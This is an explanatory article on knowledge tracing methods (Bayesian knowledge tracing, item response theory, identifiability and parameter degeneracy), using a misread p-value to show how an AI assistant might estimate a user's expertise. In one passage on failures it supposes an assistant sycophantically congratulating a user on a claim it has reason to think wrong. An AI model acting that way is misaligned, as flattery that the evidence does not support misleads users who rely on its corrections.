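# Knowledge tracing and how AI assistants should estimate a user's expertise

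## The problem of inferring what someone knows

Knowledge tracing is a family of statistical methods for estimating what a student knows from their record of right and wrong answers. Tutoring software uses these methods to decide when a student can stop practising one skill and go on to the next (Doroudi and Brunskill, *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, 2019). A student who stops too early carries a gap into later lessons, while one who stops too late spends time on something they already know.

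AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude face a related problem. They answer people whose knowledge nobody has tested, and an explanation that suits a statistician may be useless to a first-year student.

In both cases the difficulty is that nobody can observe knowledge directly. Researchers call it latent knowledge because others must infer it from what a person does or says. They can observe a response, which is an answer to a question or problem that the software usually scores as right or wrong. A single response is weak evidence, because students sometimes guess correctly and sometimes slip on things they know. To make the task manageable, the designers of a tutor divide its subject into knowledge components, which are single skills or ideas that the software tracks separately. Adding fractions could be one component, and knowing what a p-value means could be another.

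*A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) represents a student's record as a sequence of triples (e, a, r), where e is the exercise, a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r is any side information, such as the time the student took. A method may estimate two different probabilities from this sequence. The mastery probability is the chance that the student has the knowledge component, and the response probability is the chance that the student's next answer will be right. Because students can guess, the response probability is above zero even for a student who certainly lacks the component.

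A tutor needs to know what a student has mastered, but predictions can be checked only against the student's responses. Liu and colleagues note that researchers therefore mostly judge their methods by how well they predict answers. A common score is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only this ability to rank answers, which researchers call discrimination.

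### From programming tutors to language models

Knowledge tracing is based on mastery learning, in which each student works on a topic until reaching a set standard. Liu and colleagues trace related research to the late 1970s. The term "knowledge tracing" comes from Albert Corbett and John Anderson, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, who adapted a calculation that Richard Atkinson published in 1972.

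Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, describe software that taught students to write short programs in Lisp, Pascal or Prolog. The tutor contained several hundred rules for writing programs and treated each rule as a knowledge component. As a student entered a solution, the tutor compared each step with its rules, gave immediate feedback, and updated the probability that the student had learned the relevant rule. It calculated this probability using four parameters, for initial knowledge, learning, guesses and slips. After the student finished the required exercises in a section, the tutor assigned more until the probability for every rule in that section was at least 0.95.

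Twenty-five students worked through the first part of the Lisp course in this way. The tutor assigned them between 1 and 49 exercises beyond the 40 required, with an average of 23. Its predictions of how often students would get each step right correlated with the actual figures at 0.71. By the final quiz, the tutor had counted every student as having mastered the rules, yet those who had needed more exercises to reach that point tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.44).

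Some of the explanations Corbett and Anderson offer are harmless. For instance, the quiz used a different programming environment, and study habits may have played a part. A more fundamental explanation is that a beginner can learn to take the first item from a simple Lisp list by relying on an everyday notion of a list, without grasping that Lisp lists can contain other lists. Such a student gets the early exercises right using a rule that later fails. Corbett and Anderson conceded that the tutor could follow how students handled symbols but could not directly track whether they understood what they were doing. This limit matters even more in conversation, because people can learn a field's vocabulary well before they understand its ideas.

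Knowledge tracing then spread to the group's other tutors. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Tutors*, report that keeping students in a section until they mastered its rules had a substantial effect on achievement. The software can use its estimates this way only if teachers let pupils move ahead at their own pace. Anderson and colleagues mention that public school teachers had been unwilling to do so, and that teachers in Pittsburgh had only recently agreed.

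In 2015 Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing, in which a recurrent neural network learns its own internal summary of the student from the sequence of answers. According to *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), it predicted answers better than the Bayesian method did, but the model was more complex. Later tutors were built on large language models, which let a developer set up a fluent tutor with a single prompt instead of writing the teaching rules by hand, as designers of earlier conversational tutors had to. *DeepTutor* (2026) notes that these newer systems cover many subjects and converse flexibly, but often put less emphasis on an explicit model of the learner that a person could inspect.

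The older methods are not obsolete. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) tested how well several models could predict whether students on a mathematics platform would answer their next question correctly. Three specialised tracing models were right 72% to 73% of the time. Predicting from how often students in general got each question right gave 66.5% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini reached 58.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5%. Both language models are small and now out of date, so these results do not show how well the best current ones could do.

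Much of the gap probably arose because the specialised models had learned from 512,000 earlier responses to the same pool of questions. Fine-tuning Llama 1B, a very small language model, on responses from the platform raised its accuracy from 33.5% to 71.0%, although the starting figure was low partly because some answers were in the wrong format. An assistant in an ordinary conversation lacks such data, because thousands of other people have not already answered its user's question.

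### A mistaken sentence about a p-value

Suppose a user writes to an AI assistant, "p was 0.03, so there is a 3% chance the null hypothesis is true." The user uses technical terms fluently, but the claim is false.

To see why, imagine that the user has compared patients who took a new drug with patients who took a placebo. The null hypothesis is that the drug makes no difference. Two groups of patients will nearly always differ a little by luck, so the p-value measures how unusual the observed difference would be if the drug did nothing. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. A p-value of 0.03 therefore means that, if the drug did nothing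 and the test's other assumptions held, about 3 trials in 100 would show a difference at least this large.

The user has turned the condition around:

- The p-value is P(data at least this extreme | null hypothesis true).
- The user's 3% is meant as P(null hypothesis true | data).

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so the p-value cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true. Calculating that probability also requires knowing how plausible the null hypothesis was beforehand and how often a drug that works would produce data like these.

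A p-value can be far from the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose 1,000 trials each test a different drug, and 900 of the drugs do nothing. About 27 of those 900 trials will give a p-value of 0.03 or less by chance. If 60 of the 100 trials of working drugs do too, the null hypothesis is true in 27 of the 87 trials that meet the cut-off, or 31%. If half of the 1,000 drugs work instead, with the same cut-off and the same detection rate for working drugs, it is true in 15 out of 315, or about 5%.

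People commonly mistake a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts this first in a list of 25 misinterpretations, with the example of reading a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the null hypothesis is true. The mistake is understandable because, as *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* points out, most researchers want to know how probable their hypothesis is given the data, and the p-value is the inverse of that.

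Highly trained people make the same mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, from students to statisticians. In one of those studies, participants were given six false statements about a significant result, and 80% of those who taught research methods accepted at least one.

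In an earlier survey, *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*, Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel (2022) asked 75 doctoral students and 64 statisticians and epidemiologists what a p-value of 0.024 shows about the null hypothesis. The answer "it shows that H0 is improbable" was wrong by the survey's standard, but 53% of the students and 73% of the statisticians and epidemiologists chose it. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, and calling a hypothesis improbable is a milder claim than giving it a 3% chance. Still, most people in both groups made this error, and the specialists made it more often than the students, so the error is poor evidence that someone is a beginner. The user's sentence is good evidence about one knowledge component, the meaning of a p-value, but it doesn't show whether the user is in a first statistics course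 or has published for twenty years.

### Evidence, estimate and action

To reply well to this user, the assistant first collects evidence, such as the message itself, earlier turns of the conversation, a file the user has shared, or the answer to a question it asks. From this evidence it forms an expertise estimate, which is a belief about what the user knows in this domain, together with how uncertain that belief is. It then acts on the estimate, for example by correcting the sentence in a line, explaining hypothesis testing from the beginning, or asking what the user plans to do with the result.

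*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes tutoring as a loop with the same parts, in which the learner's reaction to each action supplies new evidence. The LongTutor benchmark scores each part separately. In the version that *RegulaTutor* (2026) uses, each of 1,000 cases includes 199 records of a student's past work, and the scores cover a system's use of the evidence, its diagnosis and its teaching.

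Separate marks are useful because a system can succeed at one step and fail at the next, for example by correctly estimating what a learner knows and then not using that estimate. When Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of language-model tutors, they found an explicit model of the learner's state in only 20, and in 14 of those the tutor used it to choose a later action. Only 9 studies included all of an estimate, an action that depended on it, an explicit teaching policy and a measured outcome. These counts describe the studies that the survey selected, and commercial tutors may differ.

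Two of the failures that matter most for assistants occur at different steps. Stereotyping distorts the estimate of what a user knows by substituting the user's actual or presumed group for evidence about that user. If the user here mentioned being a nurse, an assistant would be stereotyping if it concluded from the job alone that the user needed an introduction to statistics. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user in ways the evidence does not support, usually occurs when the assistant acts on its estimate. For example, an assistant might congratulate the user on a strong result despite having every reason to think the sentence wrong. A better estimate would not prevent this, since the assistant already had a good one.

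### How an assistant's position differs from a tutor's

Corbett and Anderson chose the exercises, knew what counted as a correct step, and worked with students who had enrolled to learn. A general-purpose assistant rarely has any of these advantages.

- There is no fixed curriculum. The tutor in the 1992 study tracked 35 rules across seven sections of a Lisp course, and its designers had written all of them down beforehand. Nobody has a list of components for everything that people bring to an assistant, and improvising one is risky. Adak and colleagues warn that a wrong or overly coarse set of components produces estimates that are consistent with one another and still educationally wrong.
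- Few of the user's messages are answers that anyone could grade. The sentence about the p-value is unusual in containing a claim that is plainly right or wrong. A request to fix some code or shorten a paragraph contains nothing to score, and the clues to what its writer knows lie in wording, detail and omissions. Omissions are especially hard to read, because a user who never mentions confidence intervals may understand them perfectly well.
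- The user picks the topics. When a tutor is in doubt about a component, it can set another exercise on it. An assistant mostly sees what the user chooses to bring up, and people tend to ask about the things they are stuck on. An assistant that treated those questions as a fair sample would underrate a capable person who came with one hard problem.
- The goal is often to finish a task and not to learn. A good tutor may hold back the answer and offer a hint, and Adak and colleagues describe tutors that score high on completing tasks and low on teaching because they simply hand over solutions. For someone with a report due tonight, handing over the solution may be exactly the right service.

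Because of the last difference, a tutor has to decide whether a student may stop practising, while the assistant has to decide what to put in its next reply. A threshold such as 0.95 works well enough for the tutor's decision. But if the user is about to copy the sentence about the 3% chance into a report, the assistant should correct it whether or not the user wants a lesson in statistics. How much it should explain depends on what the user already knows and is trying to do.

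## How Bayesian knowledge tracing updates an estimate

Researchers now call the method in Corbett and Anderson's programming tutor Bayesian knowledge tracing, or BKT. In *StanBKT*, Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026) describe it as one of the most widely used ways of modelling students, partly because people can see what each part of the calculation means.

BKT is a hidden Markov model, which is a model of a state that changes over time and that nobody can observe except through the signs it produces. Here the hidden state is whether a student has a particular knowledge component, and the signs are the student's right and wrong answers. "Markov" refers to a simplification: the student's next state depends on the present one, and not on how the student reached it. The original model has four parameters for each component:

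- Initial knowledge (p₀) is the probability that the student has the component before the first exercise on it.
- Learning (T) is the probability that a student who lacks the component acquires it at one opportunity to use it.
- Guess (G) is the probability that a student who lacks the component answers correctly.
- Slip (S) is the probability that a student who has the component answers wrongly.

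Designers usually estimate these values from earlier students' answers, choosing the values that make those answers most probable, though this method may not recover the true values. Corbett and Anderson at first used the same four values for every programming rule, and the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.47. Letting the values differ between rules raised it to 0.85, but that figure is biased upward because they fitted the new values to the same answers. The correlation of 0.71 from the later Lisp class is a fairer test, since those parameter values came from the previous study.

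### From one answer to the next estimate

Let p be the current mastery probability. A student can answer correctly either by having the component and not slipping, which has probability p(1 − S), or by lacking it and guessing correctly, which has probability (1 − p)G. Bayes' rule divides the first probability by the sum of the two to give the probability of mastery after a right answer. The calculation for a wrong answer is the same, except that the two probabilities are pS for a slip and (1 − p)(1 − G) for a failed guess.

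- After a right answer, the estimate becomes p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G].
- After a wrong answer, it becomes pS / [pS + (1 − p)(1 − G)].

The student may also have learned from the exercise, so the model then raises the estimate. If q is the estimate after the answer, the estimate for the next exercise is p = q + (1 − q)T. The probability of a correct answer to that exercise is p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G.

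Suppose that initial knowledge is 0.3, learning is 0.1, guess is 0.2 and slip is 0.1. Of 100 students like this, 30 have the component and 27 of them answer correctly. Of the 70 who lack it, 14 guess correctly. That makes 41 right answers in total, so a right answer raises the estimate from 0.30 to 27/41, or 0.66. The learning step then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which brings the estimate to 0.69.

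If the same student gets the next exercise wrong, the estimate falls from 0.69 to 0.22, and the learning step then raises it to 0.30.

| Stage | Mastery probability | Response probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| After a right answer | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| After a following wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The order of the answers affects the estimate. A wrong answer followed by a right one leaves it at 0.49, rather than the 0.30 that results from the reverse order, because the student may have learned the component in between. If the learning parameter were zero, the order would make no difference.

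Some researchers also use the name BKT for a simpler calculation that ignores individual answers and predicts the average for a whole class. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* distinguishes the two and shows that the class average follows an exponential curve. With the values above, the expected share of right answers after n exercises is 0.9 − 0.49 × 0.9ⁿ, which starts at 41% and reaches 73% after ten exercises. A tutor needs the version that updates on each student's answers, because the class curve is the same for a student who got everything right and one who got everything wrong.

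### How much one answer proves

The effect of an answer is easier to see in odds. The odds of mastery are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.3 means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

- A right answer multiplies the odds by (1 − S)/G, which here is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.
- A wrong answer multiplies the odds by S/(1 − G), which here is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

The first right answer raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.93, which corresponds to the probability of 0.66 found above, before the learning step. Each multiplier is the ratio of how often students who have the component give that answer to how often students who lack it do. With these values, a wrong answer is stronger evidence than a right one because it divides the odds by eight, and one right answer is not enough to cancel it if we ignore learning.

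The guess rate therefore limits how much a right answer can raise the estimate. Since 1 − S cannot exceed 1, a right answer can multiply the odds of mastery by at most 1/G. On a true-or-false question, where guesses are right half the time, the odds can at most double. With a slip rate of 0.1, a right answer to such a question raises a mastery probability of 0.3 only to 0.44. A right answer to an open question that people without the component get right 5% of the time would raise it to 0.89. Once the learning step is included, a student who makes no mistakes passes the tutor's 0.95 threshold after three answers if the guess rate is 0.2, and after six if it is 0.5.

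A higher slip rate likewise makes a wrong answer weaker evidence that the skill hasn't been learned. If the slip rate were 0.3 instead of 0.1, a wrong answer would multiply the odds by 0.375 instead of 0.125.

This arithmetic works for any sign of knowledge, including a remark in a conversation. In the survey by Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel, 73% of specialists misread a p-value, compared with 53% of doctoral students. If those figures are taken at face value, the error multiplies the odds that a respondent is a specialist rather than a doctoral student by 0.73/0.53, or about 1.4.

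Multiplying the odds again for each new answer is valid only if the answers are independent once we know whether the student has the component, and often they aren't. The Lisp beginners who relied on an everyday notion of a list could get every simple exercise right with the same shortcut. With a guess rate of 0.2, five right answers multiply the odds by more than 1,800, but for such a student the last four add almost no evidence to the first. A different kind of exercise, such as one with a list inside another list, would provide more evidence than several repeats.

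The calculation also treats the parameters as known. If the guess rate in the worked example could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the estimate after the first right answer could be anywhere from 0.81 down to 0.61. Most BKT software reports only one best value for each parameter. Pradhan and colleagues wrote theirs to estimate a range of plausible values and carry that uncertainty through to the mastery probability.

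### What the model assumes, and how researchers have relaxed it

BKT treats knowledge as all or nothing. A mastery probability of 0.5 means an even chance that the student knows the component, not that the student half understands it. This all-or-nothing assumption is more plausible for a narrow component, such as knowing that a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, than for statistics as a whole. Some later versions add intermediate states or give credit for partly correct answers.

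The original model also leaves out forgetting. This can be added with one more parameter, F, the probability that a student who has the component loses it between one opportunity and the next. The learning step then becomes q(1 − F) + (1 − q)T. However, F doesn't depend on how much time passes between opportunities, so the model gives a student the same chance of forgetting after a month as after a minute.

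Kadir (2026), in *Frac-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny*, tested whether accounting for elapsed time would improve BKT, using 676,848 responses from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system. When the chance of changing state depended on the time since the last exercise, BKT had an AUC of 0.524, compared with 0.527 when it did not. The time-dependent version also did no better on answers given after a gap of two weeks or more. A more elaborate model with a long-term memory term reached 0.586, but it did equally well overall without that term, and slightly better after long gaps.

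This is weak evidence that time is unimportant. Both versions of BKT were barely better than chance, and a different kind of model that counted practice within several time windows reached 0.606 after the two-week gaps.

Another assumption is that components are independent, so an answer about one doesn't change the estimate for any other. Liu and colleagues describe an extension, dynamic Bayesian knowledge tracing, that links components in a network. If two components are prerequisites for a third, the probability that a student has the third depends on the estimates for the other two. For example, someone who clearly doesn't understand conditional probability is unlikely to understand p-values.

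BKT also assumes that all exercises on a component are equally hard and that the same parameters fit every student. A model can account for difficulty fairly easily by giving each exercise its own guess and slip rates. Differences between students are harder to account for, because the software has no record of a new student.

Corbett and Anderson found real differences between students when they split their class by quiz score and fitted the model to each half. Average initial knowledge was 0.63 for the stronger half and 0.49 for the weaker half. They suspected that using the same values for every student made the tutor underestimate students who were doing well and overestimate those who were struggling.

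In *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, Khajah handles new students by running the model at 13 levels of general ability, all weighted equally at first. After each answer, the software shifts weight towards the levels that predicted that answer best. A student's results on one component can then inform predictions about another, and the software needs no other information about the student.

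In this model, higher ability raises the guess rate and lowers the slip rate. If ability rises by one unit on the model's scale, which runs from −3 to 3, the worked example's guess rate goes from 0.2 to 0.40 and its slip rate from 0.1 to 0.04. A right answer then multiplies the odds of mastery by only 2.4, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.07. A generally able student can often reach the right answer without having mastered the particular component, so a right answer is weaker evidence of mastery and a wrong answer is stronger evidence against it.

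The probabilities of a guess and a slip may also vary from answer to answer. Baker, Corbett and Aleven proposed in 2008 that the software estimate them for each answer from its context. For instance, it might treat a very fast answer as more likely to be a guess. This method improves the fit on some data sets and worsens it on others.

*Contextual Slip and Prediction of Student Performance* (Baker et al., 2010) compared the contextual version with older ones on tests students took after using the tutor. It found that slips during tutoring helped predict the test results even after accounting for the BKT estimate. Some errors the model had classified as careless may have been signs of shallow knowledge.

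Finally, the learning parameter stays the same however well or badly someone teaches. In *Learning meets Assessment*, Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues (2018) compare the model to a cannon, whose shot follows a path fixed almost entirely at the start, and a teacher to a pilot, who can steer. One extension makes the parameters depend on whether the tutor has just given help. Beck and colleagues applied it to a reading tutor in 2008 and found that help increased learning and also affected immediate performance by changing the guess rate. The distinction between learning and immediate performance matters for an AI assistant too, because a user who answers correctly just after reading an explanation may only be repeating it.

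### The link to item response theory

Test designers have a separate method for inferring knowledge from answers, called item response theory (IRT). It describes a person by a continuous quantity, ability (θ), and a question by its difficulty (b). In the simplest version, the probability of a right answer is e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)). This is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises smoothly towards 100% as ability increases. A fuller version sets the minimum probability above 0% to account for guessing and the maximum below 100% to account for careless errors.

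That fuller version of IRT has the same form as BKT's prediction. BKT's response probability can be written as G + (1 − S − G)p, where G is the floor, 1 − S is the ceiling, and p is the probability that the student is in the learned state. IRT uses a smooth function of ability and difficulty in place of p.

Deonovic and colleagues showed that the two models can coincide. If forgetting is possible and a student keeps practising for a long time, the probability of being in the learned state, before considering the student's answers, settles at T/(T + F), where T is the learning rate and F is the forgetting rate. If learning is 0.1 and forgetting is 0.025, it settles at 0.8, and with the earlier guess and slip rates the student gets 76% of answers right. If ability is defined as the logarithm of T and difficulty as the logarithm of F, T/(T + F) is exactly the simple IRT formula.

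Getting a normal IRT model from this requires a learning rate for each person and a forgetting rate for each question, whereas standard BKT sets both rates for each component. Ability then means how readily a person learns, and difficulty means how easily people forget what a question requires. The link fails without forgetting, because every student would eventually reach the learned state and answer correctly with probability 1 − S. It therefore describes only the long-run outcome of learning and forgetting, and doesn't make the two methods interchangeable while someone is still learning.

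Standard item response theory treats ability as fixed and is well suited to ranking people on a test, although newer versions let ability change over time. Bayesian knowledge tracing tracks changes in what a person knows and keeps a separate estimate for each knowledge component. A single ability score could correctly place an experienced researcher near the top in statistics without showing that this person misreads p-values.

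### What the extensions achieve

Khajah combined the two approaches by adding student ability and exercise difficulty to BKT. The plain model in this comparison already allowed forgetting. Khajah trained each model on some students and tested it on others, with these AUCs:

| Data | Plain BKT | With student ability | With exercise difficulty | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, 2005–06 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
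| Pre-algebra, 2006–07 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Engineering statics | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Adding both student ability and exercise difficulty raised the AUC by 0.03 or more on six of the eight datasets. In engineering statics, the gain came almost entirely from exercise difficulty, so assuming that exercises are equally hard had made predictions worse there. In the 2015 ASSISTments data, each component had only one exercise, so there were no differences in difficulty to model, and the extra parameters made predictions worse. Letting ability also affect learning and forgetting raised the AUC by at most another 0.02.

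AUCs are comparable only within a study. On the 2017 ASSISTments data, plain BKT has an AUC of 0.64 in Khajah's table and 0.527 in Kadir's test, which used a different implementation and predicted later answers by students already in the data.

A much simpler method can also outperform BKT. Performance factors analysis counts a student's earlier right and wrong answers on a component, weights each count, adds a term for how easy the component is, and converts the total into the probability of a correct response. *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (2026) compares the two methods on 41,228 responses from 623 students who were not in the training data, again from ASSISTments 2009. BKT had an AUC of 0.672, and performance factors analysis had 0.698. Using each component's average success rate as the prediction gave 0.623.

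Performance factors analysis has no hidden state, however, so it predicts answers without giving a mastery probability.

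## When different accounts of knowledge fit the same answers

In the worked example of BKT, the four parameter values were given. The designers of a real tutor have to estimate them from students' answers, and sometimes very different values fit the answers about equally well. A tutor using one set of values could then classify a component as mastered when a tutor using another set would not, even with the same answers from the same student.

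Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of parameter values could have produced the observed distribution of data. Researchers disagreed for ten years about whether BKT is identifiable. Much of the disagreement arose because some treated the average score of a class at each exercise as the data, while others used every student's whole sequence of answers.

### One average curve, three accounts of the class

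Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, compared three sets of parameter values. All three have a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05, but they differ in how many students know the component at the start and how often the other students guess correctly.

| | No guessing | Some guessing | Much guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Guess rate | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
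| Share of right answers, first exercise | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Share of right answers, tenth exercise | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Share who know the component at the tenth exercise | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

A plot of the average score at each exercise would look nearly the same in all three cases. But in the case with no guessing, more than half the class knew the component before the first exercise, while in the case with a lot of guessing, almost nobody did.

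A guess rate of 0.53 is high, but it is close to the values for the Reading Tutor, a program that listened to children reading aloud. Its speech recogniser often accepted words that a child had misread, and BKT has to count those as correct guesses. The software behind the Cognitive Tutors capped the guess rate at 0.30, which would rule out this set but not the other two.

Brett van de Sande later worked out why the curves coincide, in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*. At each exercise a fraction T of the students who lack the component learn it, so after n exercises the share who still lack it is (1 − p₀)(1 − T)ⁿ. If everyone had the component, the class would get 1 − S of its answers right. A student who lacks it is right with probability G instead, which is lower by 1 − S − G. The average score is therefore

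1 − S − (1 − S − G)(1 − p₀)(1 − T)ⁿ.

Initial knowledge and the guess rate affect this curve only through the product (1 − S − G)(1 − p₀). A higher guess rate shrinks the gap in scores between students who have the component and students who lack it, while lower initial knowledge means more students lack it, so the two changes can cancel. In Beck and Chang's examples, the product is 0.95 × 0.44, 0.65 × 0.64 and 0.42 × 0.99, which come to 0.418, 0.416 and 0.416. Infinitely many other pairs would also give 0.416.

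The choice between them affects what a tutor does. Beck and Chang calculated that students would need 24 exercises to reach a mastery probability of 0.95 if they never guess, and 32 if they guess often. (The formula above gives 21 and 29, also eight apart.) A good fit to the average score therefore doesn't show that a model describes the students' knowledge correctly.

### Prior beliefs as a remedy

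Beck and Chang addressed this problem by giving the fitting software prior distributions, which describe how plausible each parameter value is before anyone looks at the students' responses.

They expressed the priors as imaginary observations. For initial knowledge, they used nine children who knew a word and six who did not, which centres the estimate on 0.6. For learning, they used two successes and nine failures, and for slips, one error in 16 answers. For guessing, they used 19 right answers out of 28, or 0.68, because of the speech recogniser. They then added real observations to the imaginary ones, so the priors have the most influence on words that children seldom read.

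They tried this on a year of Reading Tutor data from 360 children, most of them six to eight years old, covering 3,532 different words. They treated each word as a separate knowledge component, fit the models on about half the data, and tested them on the rest. The comparison model had no priors, and its search started from the average parameter values in an earlier experiment.

| | Without priors | With priors |
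|---|---|---|
| AUC on the data used for fitting | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| AUC on new students | 0.614 | 0.620 |
| Exercises needed to master "bought" | 302 | 24 |
| Exercises needed to master "Rome" | 5,306 | 16 |
| Exercises needed to master "twist" | 22,313 | 15 |
| Words with a learning rate of 0.002 or less | 918 | 0 |
| Variation in initial knowledge explained by how common the word is | 1% | 16% |

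The two models predicted answers almost equally well, but a tutor that relied on the model without priors would have kept children reading "twist" for the rest of their schooling. The three words were drawn at random from words with different amounts of data, and the fewer readings a word had, the more implausible its estimate was.

The sensible learning rates are weak evidence because the priors nearly guaranteed them. The link with word frequency is better evidence, because children should already know more of the common words, and Beck and Chang used the same priors for every word, regardless of its frequency. Still, 16% is modest and comes from a single tutor.

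Beck and Chang concluded that even a lot of data on students' performance is not enough to estimate the BKT model properly without prior beliefs. Later researchers rejected that as a general claim.

### What whole sequences add

Averaging throws away information about which students gave which answers. Van de Sande argued that different parameters can produce the same average curve, but that this ambiguity disappears when the model is fitted to individual sequences that include both right and wrong answers. The guess rate affects the update after a right answer differently from the update after a wrong one, so changing the other parameters cannot offset a change in the guess rate in both updates. He recommended choosing the parameters that make the students' sequences most probable instead of fitting the average score.

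In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) used an existing result about hidden Markov models to prove that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters. In their view, what Beck and Chang had found was not an identifiability problem.

We can see the difference by using the three sets of values from 2007 to calculate how likely students who got the first exercise right are to get the second one right too.

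| | No guessing | Some guessing | Much guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer right, after a right one | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Second answer right, after a wrong one | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Second answer right, all students | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

If nobody guesses, a right answer proves that the student has the component, and they will get the next exercise right unless they slip. When students guess a lot, the first answer barely helps predict the second. Out of 1,000 students, about 505 would get both exercises right without guessing, compared with about 309 with a lot of guessing. The average score doesn't show this difference because students who do better than average after a right answer are balanced by those who do worse after a wrong one.

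Two answers from each student are enough to distinguish these particular sets of values, but not to determine the four unknown parameters in general. Two answers have four possible patterns, and because the pattern frequencies must add up to 100%, they give only three independent numbers. Three answers give eight patterns and seven independent numbers.

*Identifiability of Hidden Markov Models for Learning Trajectories in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Liu, Culpepper and Chen, 2023) gives conditions for identifiability in a wider class of models, in which a student may have any combination of several skills. For BKT with one component, conditions of this kind are modest. Each student must give at least three answers, some students but not all must have the component at the start, and learning must not be certain. Students who have the component must also have a different success rate from those who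 lack it.

In this wider class the parameters are identifiable only up to a swap of labels. The answers may show that students are in one of two states, with success rates of 90% and 20%, but a person has to label the 90% state as knowledge.

These proofs assume unlimited data from students who learn exactly as the model describes, and they don't explain what went wrong with "twist". Beck and Chang had illustrated the problem with average curves, but they fitted the Reading Tutor's models with expectation-maximisation, which uses each child's sequence of answers. The fits were still absurd. A shortage of data probably contributed for rarer words, but later work points to two other causes: students may not learn as BKT assumes, and the fitting software may stop at the wrong values.

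### A best fit that no longer means what it should

Doroudi and Brunskill use the term semantic degeneracy when the best-fitting model's parameters contradict their intended meaning. For example, a fitted slip rate of 45% means people who "know" a skill get nearly half their answers wrong.

Even when exactly one set of values fits best, it may describe something other than knowledge. This problem is different from a lack of identifiability. Their 2017 paper shows how it can happen by generating data from other models of learning and fitting BKT to that data.

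Gradual learning is the clearest case. In a 2019 paper, Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who never passed from not knowing to knowing in one step. Instead, their chance of answering correctly rose with each exercise, according to the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γi)), where θ is the student's starting ability, i is the number of the exercise, and γ is the learning rate, which was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. Starting ability averaged −2, so a typical student began with about a 12% chance of being right. By the twentieth exercise, that chance had risen to about 27% for a typical slow learner and 50% for a typical fast one.

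BKT has only two levels of performance to describe this slow climb. The best fit put the lower level at 12% to 15% correct and the upper level at 55% to 59%, about where the better students were. Because the model treats the upper level as knowledge, it has to count the remaining errors as slips, with fitted slip rates between 0.41 and 0.45. The software searched a fine grid covering the whole range of parameter values, so these figures were not the result of a careless search.

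When the tutor then classified students as having mastered the component, with a mastery probability of at least 0.95, their chance of answering correctly averaged between 45% and 60%. The calculation was correct in that the students were very probably in the state that the model labels as mastery, but the label was wrong.

A high value does not always indicate degeneracy, though. The Reading Tutor's guess rate was high because its speech recogniser made mistakes, and a slip rate may be high because an exercise is badly worded. Judging whether a parameter still has its usual meaning requires knowing how the answers were produced and scored.

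### Ruling out impossible values

A formula can rule out some bad parameter values. In 2008 Baker, Corbett and Aleven pointed out that a right answer ought to raise the estimate of what a student knows. Van de Sande showed that this requires the guess and slip rates to add up to less than 1. If they add up to more, then in the model students who lack the component are more likely to answer correctly than students who have it, so a right answer lowers the estimate and a wrong answer raises it. Fitting the average curve can produce such values when a class starts well and then does worse.

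Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024), in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, added the requirement that a wrong answer should lower the estimate even after the model has allowed for learning from the exercise. This requires initial knowledge to be greater than (1 − G)T / (1 − S − G), which is 0.11 in the earlier worked example, where the guess rate (G) is 0.2, the slip rate (S) is 0.1 and learning (T) is 0.1.

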